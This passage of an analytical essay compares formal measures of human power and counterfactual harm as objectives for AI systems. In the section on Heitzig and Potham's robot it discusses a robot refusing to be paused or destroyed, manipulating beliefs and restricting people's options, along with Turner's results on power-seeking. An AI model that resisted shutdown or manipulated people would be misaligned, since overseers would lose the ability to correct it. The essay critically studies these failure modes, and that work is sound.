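The axioms for a single goal require capability to depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events. Capability must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and 1 once the person has attained it. Before then, it must be less than 1 and rise with the capabilities she may have one step later. If two situations can lead to the same next state with the same probability, that state must not affect which situation is better. More than one formula meets these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for practical reasons.

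They then propose seven axioms for combining a person's capabilities:

- *Neutrality*: the score depends on how attainable the goals are, and not on which goals they are.
- *Monotonicity*: the score rises continuously with each capability.
- *Independence*: a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them scores higher.
- *Unreachable goals*: adding a goal that the person can't attain leaves the score unchanged.
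- *Reliability*: shifting some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score.
- *Delay*: reducing all capabilities by the same factor doesn't change the order of two situations.
- *Additivity*: if a person faces two unconnected situations, and each of her goals combines one goal from each, her score is the sum of the two separate scores.

Neutrality, monotonicity, independence and the axiom on unreachable goals imply that the score depends on a sum with one term for each goal. If we add reliability, each term must grow faster than the capability it measures. The delay axiom then requires each term to be the capability raised to a power greater than 1, and additivity requires the score to use the logarithm of the sum. For example, someone with two separate corridors of four rooms each has 16 possible pairs of rooms, and log₂ 16 = 4, which is the sum of the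 scores of 2 for each corridor.

Neutrality is the axiom most open to dispute. It resembles Pattanaik and Xu's anonymity axiom and has similar results. If the robot closes door A, Ann can attain only three of her four goals, and her score falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Closing door D lowers her score by the same amount, although she would miss room A and has no use for room D. Heitzig and Potham also require every state to belong to at least one goal, so the designer must include the painful shock in some goal. If the shock is a goal of its own, adding the door that leads to it raises Ann's score from 2 to 2.32 bits.

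As with counting options, the best argument for neutrality is that the robot doesn't know what people want. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot with some evidence of this could replace the plain sum with an average weighted by its current beliefs. Closing A would then count for more than closing D. But the robot would again depend on its guesses about what Ann wants, which the score was meant to avoid.

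Rewarding reliability is also questionable. Suppose a person can attain one goal 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. Changing these figures to 90 and 10 raises her score from −0.94 to −0.29 bits when $\zeta = 2$. Her average chance of success across the two goals is unchanged, but if she has the second goal, her chance of attaining it falls by three-quarters.

### Average value over many reward functions

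Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had already defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represented goals as reward functions and averaged the best return an agent could get under each. Their measure, which they write as POWER, is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

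Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions $R$, and $V^*_R$ is the expected return of an agent that acts optimally under $R$. The formula leaves out $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward for each room is an independent, uniform random number between 0 and 1, and Ann stays in the room she chooses. If she has $k$ rooms to choose from, her POWER is the average value of the highest of their $k$ rewards, which is $k/(k+1)$. It is 0.5 after the funnel, 0.8 if the robot leaves her alone, and 0.875 after the clutter. This distribution treats all rooms alike, so the ranking is the same as for a count of rooms, although each extra room adds less than the one before.

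The ranking depends on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If every reward function that $\mathcal{D}$ covers rewards only being in room D, someone locked in room D has as much POWER as anyone can have. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the related point that numerical claims about power-seeking by machines need precise assumptions about the distribution of their utility functions.

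The two measures are closely connected in the corridor. If Ann chooses perfectly, and each reward function gives 1 for a single room and 0 elsewhere, with all of them equally likely, POWER is the average of her undiscounted capabilities. Heitzig and Potham's score with $\zeta = 1$ is then the logarithm of the product of POWER and the number of goals. Heitzig and Potham depart from POWER by favouring goals that people can reach reliably and by modelling how people really behave instead of assuming that they act optimally.

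That second change addresses a problem that Turner and colleagues illustrate with a lottery. Some sequence of choices would lead a person to buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win. In a more formal example, an agent can go left, where half its actions lead to one result and half to another, or right, where there are three possible results but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. A perfect agent has more POWER on the right, but an agent that will never find those two actions is better off on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

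Turner and colleagues also compare POWER with empowerment. In one example, an agent can choose an intermediate result and a later result independently in the first environment, but in the second its intermediate choice restricts the later one. The agent has the same empowerment in both, because the usual definition depends only on the final state, but it typically has more POWER in the first.

Their main theorems concern the machine's own power. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for the machine to keep its options open. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such results don't show that real AI agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The same kind of measure can be used for the people around a machine whether or not Thorstad is right.

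### What a robot with this objective would do

Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores at different times into a long-term objective, giving extra weight to those with the least power. Their robot usually chooses the highest-scoring actions, but not always, because the score may leave out something important about power. They derive its behaviour in several simplified situations.

*It offers a limited menu.* Suppose each action on a menu of $k$ leads to a different goal. A person with rationality $\beta_h$ chooses the action she intends with probability $e^{\beta_h}/(e^{\beta_h}+k-1)$, and otherwise chooses one of the others at random. A longer menu covers more goals but produces more mistakes, and the best length is about

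$$k^* \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has six items. The person gets what she intended 60 per cent of the time and scores 1.09 bits. With 20 items, she succeeds 28 per cent of the time and scores 0.65 bits. An empowerment-maximising robot would offer as many items as possible. The advantage of the shorter menu depends on the assumption that every extra item makes mistakes more likely, which may not be true of a menu in alphabetical order.

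*It asks for confirmation.* A person wants the robot to do A or B and makes a mistake at each step with probability $\epsilon$. The robot acts after $k$ matching instructions, and any mismatch sends them back to the beginning. Her discounted chance of getting what she wants is

$$\frac{\gamma_h^k (1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\big)}$$

With $\gamma_h = 0.99$ and a mistake rate of 10 per cent, this is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The robot therefore asks once, and she gives the instruction twice in total. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) said that it would ask twice. The calculation assumes that the robot considers only her present power and has committed to obeying a confirmed instruction.

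*It makes commitments.* If Ann knows what the robot will do when she presses each button, she can plan accordingly and attain more of her goals. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for the robot, committing to what it would have done anyway is at least as good as any alternative. The proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out. It also assumes that the robot always takes the highest-scoring action and that the person doesn't care about the commitment for its own sake.

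*The robot usually allows people to pause it but not to destroy it.* Either button gives a person one more thing to control, but she loses the robot's help only temporarily if she pauses it and permanently if she destroys it. In the model, she presses each button with a fixed probability whenever she can. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, she has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button working if her probability of pausing it at any step is below about 1/11.

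That threshold seems far too generous. The proof uses a penalty that falls as a power of the number of bits, for instance 1/100 for someone with 100 bits. In the objective defined earlier in the same paper, with its inequality parameters set to 1, the penalty halves with every extra bit. If the robot's help adds $d$ bits and the probability of a pause is $p$, the robot then prefers a working pause button to no buttons at all only if

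$$\gamma_r\, p\,(2^d - 1) < 1$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor, 0.99 in the example. The robot always leaves the button working when its help adds one bit, but when its help adds ten bits, it does so only if $p$ is below about one in a thousand. A very helpful robot would therefore hardly ever let anyone pause it. The same is true of a faulty robot that overestimates how helpful it is, which is more worrying because people most need to be able to stop a robot when it is faulty.

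Heitzig and Potham list several effects that may be unwelcome:

- The robot may manipulate people's beliefs.
- It may refuse to let people destroy it, or even pause it.
- It may widen the gap in power between people and AI systems, for example by making discoveries that only the AI can understand.
- It may move power from one person to another, or from one time to another.

They add that it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power overall. But overall power here is measured by the score, which they chose not to maximise fully because it might be wrong. They also suggest precautions, such as having the robot assume a small chance that it will break down or start working against people, to discourage it from making them dependent on it.

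The 2025 paper also included an experiment in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid and only the robot could open it. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of her way, without any information about where she wanted to go. This supports the claim that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, although here almost any goal she might have had required opening the same door.

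### How much behaviour reveals about a goal

Ann's goal may also be visible in what happens. If she goes straight to the room she wants, an observer can work out her goal from where she ends up. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, use this idea to connect goal-attainment power with empowerment. Let $G$ be the person's goal, which an observer considers equally likely to be any of $N$ goals. Let $A_h$ be her actions and $\xi$ the sequence of states that follows. They prove that

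$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A_h \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}_h(s)$$

The quantities, from left to right, are:

- $B(s)$, a floor calculated from the person's goal-attainment score;
- $I(G;\xi \mid s)$, called goal revelation, which is how much the course of events tells the observer about her goal;
- $I(A_h \to \xi \mid s)$, her realised influence, which is a form of effective empowerment;
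- $\mathfrak{E}_h(s)$, her empowerment.

The lower bound applies if no course of events satisfies two goals at once. If the person usually succeeds, an observer who assumes that she wanted what she got will usually be right. Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts that success rate into a minimum amount of information that the outcome reveals about her goal. This goal revelation can't exceed realised influence, because her goal affects the world only through her actions. Realised influence can't exceed empowerment, which is a maximum over all ways of acting.

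When all four of Ann's doors work and she goes straight for her goal, every quantity in the chain is 2 bits. When each door jams half the time, goal revelation, realised influence and empowerment are all 1 bit, but the floor is 0 if $\zeta = 2$.

The chain gives no guarantee in the other direction. The example of the robot and the seven useless switches showed that a person can have high empowerment and attain nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a scrambled interface to show that the same is true of goal revelation. A person has two possible goals, and a working interface gives her the one she wants 90 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent of the time, it fails in a way that doesn't depend on her goal. An observer learns her goal, worth 1 bit, in nine cases out of ten, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose somebody swaps the two outcomes. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits,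 because the observer can identify her goal just as often by assuming that she wanted the outcome she didn't get. But she now never gets what she wants, and the floor drops from 0.531 bits to zero.

The example assumes that the person keeps acting as before. If she noticed the swap, she could reverse her choices and succeed 90 per cent of the time again. The scrambled interface could therefore leave her with almost full power or none, depending on how quickly the model assumes she learns.

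Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random states, 50 in each of 1,000 environments. In each state, a person chose among eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and she always took the action most likely to attain her goal. The inequalities held in every state. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

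Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best of the 50 states in 57.8 per cent of environments, and goal revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8 per cent. Two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2 per cent of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. The disagreements were mostly small, since the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. However, the test favoured agreement because it included no useless outcomes and no scrambling. It also used $\zeta = 1$, which the reliability axiom rules out.

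Another of their results gives a floor on goal revelation that a company could calculate from records of how people use its system:

$$I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\ge\; \bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}$$

$\bar P$ is the proportion of occasions on which people attain the goal they are pursuing, and $\bar K$ is the average number of goals that the outcome satisfies, intended or not. With four goals, a 90 per cent success rate and one goal satisfied each time, the floor is 1.37 bits. If people never got what they wanted but always got one of the other three things, the floor would still be 0.42 bits, so anyone monitoring a system also needs to check the success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this figure for monitoring only, because a system trained to raise it could corrupt it.

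### The list of goals and the model of Ann

All these figures depend on which goals the designer lists and how the robot expects people to behave. The table gives Ann's goal-attainment power in bits, with $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting. The listed goals are either the four original rooms or all eight, including the four empty rooms that the clutter adds. Ann either makes no mistakes or follows the menu model with $\beta_h = 1$, in which case she opens the door she intends 48 per cent of the time when there are four doors and 31 per cent when there are seven.

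| Robot's action | Four goals, no mistakes | Eight goals, no mistakes | Four goals, frequent mistakes | Eight goals, frequent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 2 | 2 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Gamble | 2 | 2 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Clutter | 1.58 | 2.81 | −1.78 | −0.56 |
| Funnel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ann makes no mistakes, the clutter is worse than leaving her alone when the list has four goals and better when it has eight, just as it was when we counted options. Requiring every state to belong to some goal doesn't determine which list to use, because a designer could list each new room separately or put all the empty rooms into one goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may appear in many more variations than others, and that someone could manipulate the list. One alternative they offer is to make every state a goal. This removes the designer's choice of goals, but it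 gives the robot a reason to build empty rooms and to prefer seven working switches to four open doors.

If Ann makes frequent mistakes, the robot's best action is the funnel, whichever list it uses. With one door she can't choose wrongly, and with $\zeta = 2$ one certain goal scores higher than four that she attains less than half the time. The robot would therefore close three of her doors to increase its measure of her power. If the designer assumed she made fewer mistakes, with $\beta_h = 2$, leaving her alone would be better than the funnel, because it scores 1.02 bits and the funnel still scores 0.

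The gamble scores the same as leaving Ann alone in every column, because she can still enter room A whether or not it contains anything. The designer can correct this by changing the goals to finding A's prize, being in room B, and being in any empty room. If Ann makes no mistakes, all four scores then equal her empowerment when only worth counts. The designer needs the same knowledge of what she wants to choose these goals as to calculate that empowerment.

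## Counterfactual harm: what would have happened to the same person

Of the three measures first applied to Ann's corridor, only counterfactual harm ranks the gamble below leaving her alone, because it counts the cases where she loses and leaves out the cases where she gains.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) argues for this measure with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

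Of 100 patients, 50 would recover without treatment. With Treatment 1, those 50 still recover and 30 of the others do too, so 80 survive. With Treatment 2, 80 patients also survive, but the other 20 are allergic to it and die. If the allergy is equally common in patients who would and wouldn't recover untreated, 10 of those 20 would have died anyway and 10 would have recovered without treatment.

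| Per 100 patients | Survive | Survive but would have died untreated | Die but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

The expected harm is therefore 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for Treatment 2. Survival rates alone give no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues say that doctors favour Treatment 1 because the disease causes every death that follows it, whereas some patients who die after Treatment 2 would have lived without treatment.

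### Benefit minus harm

To define harm in general, let $a$ be the action, $\bar a$ the default action, $x$ the circumstances beforehand and $y$ the outcome. The affected person's utility $U$ is a number for how good the result is for her. The harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and $y^*$ runs over its possible values. A patient who died after Treatment 2 would have recovered untreated with probability 0.5, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20 per cent of patients die, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as before. The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped, so it counts only the cases in which the person ends up better off.

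Richens and colleagues prove a simple relation between the two. For any number $d$, $\max(0,d) - \max(0,-d) = d$. If $d$ is the person's actual utility minus her utility under the default, the first term is her benefit and the second is her harm. Averaging over all cases gives

$$\mathbb{E}[b \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a,x] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a,x]$$

Both treatments raise the survival rate by 0.3. Treatment 1 does so with a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and Treatment 2 with a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. The same calculation for Ann's corridor, with leaving her alone as the default, gives these figures:

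| Robot's action | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Funnel | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Clutter | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Gamble | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected utility will accept any amount of harm in return for an equal amount of benefit. The definition of counterfactual harm lets whoever uses it choose the default to compare against. It also gives odd results in some cases philosophers have discussed, such as when a thief robs someone just before another thief would have.

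### Harm aversion and risk aversion

Richens and colleagues propose that an agent should maximise the expected value of

$$V(a,x,y) = U(a,x,y) - \lambda\, h(a,x,y)$$

where $\lambda$ is its harm aversion. By the relation above, the expected value of $V$ equals the expected utility of the default, plus the expected benefit, minus $(1+\lambda)$ times the expected harm. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent requires two units of benefit for each unit of harm. It prefers Treatment 1 to Treatment 2 for any positive $\lambda$. If Treatment 2 is the only one available, the agent gives it to patients as long as 0.4 is more than $0.1(1+\lambda)$, which means for any $\lambda$ below 3.

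In the corridor, the gamble scores $6 - 3\lambda$ and leaving Ann alone scores 6, so any harm aversion rules out the gamble. But the funnel still scores 10, because it never leaves Ann with less than she would have had. A harm-averse robot would therefore close three of her doors.

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion, which usually means a dislike of outcomes that vary widely. In Richens and colleagues' example, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return in every case, or cancel the investment and give her $80 back. The default is to leave the investment alone.

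| Assistant's action | Average return | Standard deviation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $158 |
| Clever trade | $110 | $100 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $51 |

An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she loses $2,000. A risk-averse assistant maximises the average return minus a weight times its variance. As the weight rises, it multiplies the investment by less, and above a weight of about 0.0031 it cancels the investment. It never makes the clever trade, although that would leave Alice better off whatever the market did. The trade doesn't reduce the market's ordinary variation, which the assistant counts against its own action. Cancelling removes that variation, but it harms Alice whenever the investment would have returned more than $80,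 which is about 58 per cent of the time.

A harm-averse assistant never cancels. It makes the clever trade if $\lambda$ is above about 11.9 and multiplies the investment by 20 if $\lambda$ is below that. An assistant with $\lambda = 10$ would therefore give Alice a 16 per cent chance of losing twenty times as much as she would have lost anyway. The average harm is small next to an average gain of $1,900, and the formula gives the same result whether that harm comes as many small losses or a few ruinous ones. If Alice couldn't afford to lose $2,000, her utility function would have to reflect that, because harm aversion alone doesn't protect her.

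Richens and colleagues also tried their method on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with no drug as the default. They used a published statistical model, based on several randomised trials, that predicts how much each daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg, and with $\lambda = 100$ the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. They found that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the average effect by only 2 per cent.

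These percentages make the harm sound larger than it was. With the model's published parameters, expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points. Removing 90 per cent of that harm lowers the average improvement by about 0.2 points, which is worthwhile only if harm counts more than forty times as much as benefit. The model also leaves out the drug's side effects, which are an obvious reason to prefer a lower dose.

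### Why a score based on outcomes can fail

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action would give the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They prove that an agent maximising any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome may choose a strictly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if it is retrained. Such scores include the ordinary rewards used in machine learning. A designer therefore can't avoid counterfactuals by giving deaths after Treatment 2 a larger penalty than deaths after Treatment 1, because no adjustment of this kind works in all circumstances.

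The theorem requires a default and at least two other actions, and the best outcome of each action must be better for the person than the worst outcome of any other action. An agent that maximises the expected value of $V$ with a positive $\lambda$ never takes a strictly harmful action, provided it has the correct structural causal model.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose a third treatment also saves 80 per cent of patients and has an expected harm of 0.1. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0 if the allergy affects only patients who would have died anyway, and 0.2 if it affects only patients who would have lived. The survival rates are the same in both cases, so a score based on outcomes ranks Treatments 2 and 3 in the same order. Whichever treatment it favours will be the more harmful one in one of the two cases.

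The theorem shows that such changes are possible but not how common they are. The example also suggests that changing the objective isn't enough, because an agent that has seen only survival rates can't tell which patients have the allergy. For agents without a reliable causal model, Richens and colleagues suggest using the highest level of harm consistent with the data. This is safe, but it loses the distinction that motivated the definition, because the highest possible harm is 0.2 for both Treatment 1 and Treatment 2. An agent with $\lambda$ above 1.5 would then give patients neither treatment, although Treatment 1 harms nobody.

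### What a randomised trial leaves open

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so it gives reliable recovery rates for each group. But no patient can both take a drug and go without it, so the trial can't show how many of the people who recovered with the drug would have recovered without it.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give an example in which 49 per cent of patients recover with treatment and 21 per cent without it. Two very different populations of 100 patients fit these figures:

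| | Recover only if treated | Recover only if untreated | Recover either way | Recover neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible harm | 28 | 0 | 21 | 51 |
| Most possible harm | 49 | 21 | 0 | 30 |

The probability of harm could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.21, and the probability of benefit anything from 0.28 to 0.49. If $p_1$ is the recovery rate with treatment and $p_0$ the rate without it, the limits are

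$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1-p_1)$$

A larger trial wouldn't narrow this range, but information about individual patients can. If a blood test divides patients into groups with different recovery rates, researchers can calculate limits for each group and average them, which often gives a narrower range. The range shrinks to a single figure only if, within each group, at least one of the two options always gives the same result. The gamble in Ann's corridor meets this condition because the untouched room A is always worth 6, so repeated trials would show that the gamble's harm is 3.

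### Should harm count for more than an equal benefit?

Dawid and Senn think doctors don't need counterfactuals to choose a treatment. Given what a doctor knows about a patient, she should choose the treatment with the highest probability of recovery or, if some outcomes are better than others, the highest expected utility. On this view, a treatment is harmful if it lowers average utility compared with the alternative. A randomised trial can measure this "interventionist harm" without any assumption about what would have happened to the same patient under the alternative.

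Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided", mainly because it can lead to more deaths. Suppose an improved version of Treatment 2 saves 84 per cent of patients and kills 16 per cent. If the allergy is again equally common in both groups, the expected harm is 0.08. An agent with $\lambda = 1$ gives the improved treatment a score of 0.84 − 0.08 = 0.76 and Treatment 1 a score of 0.80. It therefore chooses Treatment 1, and four more patients in every hundred die. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, make the general point that when the outcome is death, policies based on counterfactual harm will usually let more people die.

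A defender of Treatment 1 can reply that a doctor's duty not to kill is stronger than her duty to save, and many people accept something like this. But before treatment, no patient knows whether she has the allergy, so every patient would choose the improved Treatment 2, which gives her a better chance of surviving. The case for Treatment 1 must therefore rest on the doctor's duty rather than on what patients would choose for themselves.

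Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened. If chance events after the decision partly determine whether a patient recovers, there may be no answer to whether she would have recovered under the other treatment. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, holds that adding unobserved variables can turn any probabilistic causal model into a deterministic one, which would supply an answer. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) argues that Dawid is right on this point, even by Pearl's own standards.

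Scott Mueller and Pearl defend the counterfactual approach on practical grounds. They argue that doctors should ideally treat the patients who will recover only if treated. Treating someone who would have the same outcome anyway is wasteful, and treating someone who would recover only if left alone is harmful. They also show that researchers can narrow the bounds on the probability of harm by combining trial data with data on what happens when patients choose for themselves.

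In an extreme example, half of the patients in a trial recover whether or not they are given a drug. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug and half decline it, and none of them recover. Since patients who choose the drug never recover with it, the recoveries in the trial's drug group must all be among those who would have declined it. By the same reasoning, the recoveries in the untreated group must all be among those who would have chosen it. The drug therefore harms everyone who would choose it and helps everyone who would decline it, although it seems to have no effect judging by the trial alone.

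Mueller and Pearl gave an example in which only a counterfactual analysis seemed to detect a harmful treatment, and concluded that this approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies". Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that Mueller and Pearl used the data on patients' choices in only one of the two analyses. In the extreme example, a doctor who has those data needs only the recovery rates for each group to see that everyone will recover if she asks each patient what they want and does the opposite. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, under Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree about whether a treatment is harmful when they use the same information.

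That reply seems right about detecting harm. But the two approaches can still lead to different treatment choices if one gives harm extra weight, as with the improved Treatment 2. The remaining disagreement is whether harm deserves that weight, which more data won't settle.

### Three options for tuberculosis

Sawant and Stensrud (2026), in *Counterfactual harm: a counter-argument*, object that counterfactual harm can rank treatments in a circle. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet made them ill. There are six possible outcomes, which score from 1 to 6:

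1. death within a year;
2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics;
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics;
4. latent tuberculosis;
5. a cure with side effects;
6. a cure without side effects.

| Option | Possible outcomes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Score of 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for five sixths | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Score of 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
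| Weak antibiotics | Score of 3 for five sixths, 6 for one sixth | 3.5 |

Sawant and Stensrud consider a rule under which a doctor switches patients to a new treatment if at least as many would do better on it as would do worse. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help between half and two thirds of patients. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones help the same proportion. The doctor therefore moves patients from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm between two thirds and five sixths of patients, so under the same rule she would then stop treating them.

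The circle arises because the rule ignores the size of each effect. Sawant and Stensrud point out that it counts a patient who avoids death the same as one who avoids side effects. Richens and colleagues weight harm by its size, which removes the circle. When harm and benefit have equal weight, benefit minus harm equals the difference in average score. That difference is zero for every pair here, so the three options tie. Scoring the outcomes differently might break the tie, but the ranking would still follow the averages, which can't form a circle.

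Giving harm extra weight doesn't bring the circle back, even if the default is always the patient's current treatment. Let $h_{12}$ be the expected harm of moving from the first treatment to the second, and so on. No patient can lose more by going directly from the first treatment to the third than she loses in the two separate steps, so

$$h_{13} \le h_{12} + h_{23}$$

Suppose each step raises average utility by at least $\lambda$ times the harm it causes. Adding the two steps shows that the direct move meets the same condition, so it is worthwhile too. However, this rule favours the patient's current treatment. In the tuberculosis example, no switch raises the average, so for any positive $\lambda$ a patient stays with the option she started on.

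Using one fixed default for every comparison also removes the circle, even if we only count patients. Each option then has a single score, the proportion it helps minus the proportion it harms relative to that default. But the order depends on which default we choose:

| Fixed default | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Strong antibiotics | No treatment | Weak antibiotics |
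| Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Strong antibiotics | No treatment |
| Weak antibiotics | No treatment | Weak antibiotics | Strong antibiotics |

(Some neighbouring options could tie, depending on how each patient's outcomes under different treatments are related.)

The objection therefore applies to counting the people an action harms when the default keeps changing, not to the definition of Richens and colleagues. But weighting by size requires someone to decide how much worse each outcome is than the next. In the December 2025 preprint of their paper, Sawant and Stensrud show that scores of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 for the six outcomes rank strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while scores of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverse the whole order. Interventionist harm depends on the same scores, so it has the same problem.

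### Limiting harm in practice

Researchers have begun to build limits on counterfactual harm into working systems. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that help people classify images by giving them a shortlist of labels they must choose from. This can make people more accurate on average, but someone who would have been right on her own will be wrong if the shortlist leaves out the correct label. This is a milder version of the funnel, because the system removes options to prevent mistakes.

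Straitouri and colleagues wanted to let designers keep the rate of such harm below a chosen limit. They assume that anyone who would pick the correct label from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter one that includes it. Under this assumption, the system causes harm only when it removes the correct label from the list of someone who would have chosen it. Designers can estimate how often this happens from records of people working alone, without first trying the system on anyone. But nobody can test the assumption, because it concerns what the same person would choose for the same image with two different lists.

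A weaker assumption is that shorter lists containing the correct label don't reduce people's average success. Researchers can test this assumption by experiment, but it gives only a range for the harm. Suppose people working alone classify 77 of 100 images correctly, and the shortlist leaves out the correct label for 2 of those 77 and for 3 of the other 23. Under the first assumption, the harm is 2 per cent. Under the weaker one, it could be as high as 22 per cent, because the upper limit also counts the 20 images that people got wrong alone but whose correct label is on the list. Straitouri and colleagues found that this range was often wide in practice.

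They tested their method on two datasets, one with 145 people working alone and one with 2,751 people using shortlists. Every system that ever shortened the list caused some harm, according to estimates based on the untestable assumption. When the limit was 1 per cent, the system that made people most accurate exceeded it, so a designer had to give up some accuracy to stay within it.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to a series of decisions, such as monthly choices of medication. Their method subtracts a penalty from each outcome, in proportion to the probability that the patient would have done better under a reference action. They assume that the data include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and its results. They must also assume a correlation $\rho$ between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. If outcomes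 follow a bell curve, with averages $r$ and $r'$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ under the chosen and reference actions, the probability of harm is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r' - r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma\sigma'}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Suppose a new drug is better by 1 point on average, and the standard deviation is 2 points with either drug. The probability of harm is 36 per cent if $\rho = 0$, 13 per cent if $\rho = 0.9$, and zero if $\rho = 1$. The data can't show which value is correct, so Li and colleagues recommend trying several.

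They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. A policy that ignored harm achieved an average outcome of 6.06 and harmed patients in an estimated 26.8 per cent of decisions. With the penalty, the estimated harm rate fell to between 6.5 and 13 per cent, depending on the size of the penalty and the assumed correlation, and the average outcome fell by between 6 and 19 per cent. The estimate for the policy that ignored harm was 26.8 per cent at every correlation they tried, although the formula implies that it should change with the correlation. They probably varied the correlation when training the policies but not when measuring the harm. If so, the test doesn't show how far the measured harm depends on the assumed correlation, which nobody can check.

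## Harm as being caused to be worse off

The definition that Richens and colleagues turned into a statistic is moral philosophy's counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, explains "without it" using possible worlds. Of the worlds where the event doesn't happen, we take the one most like the actual world and check whether the person is better off there.

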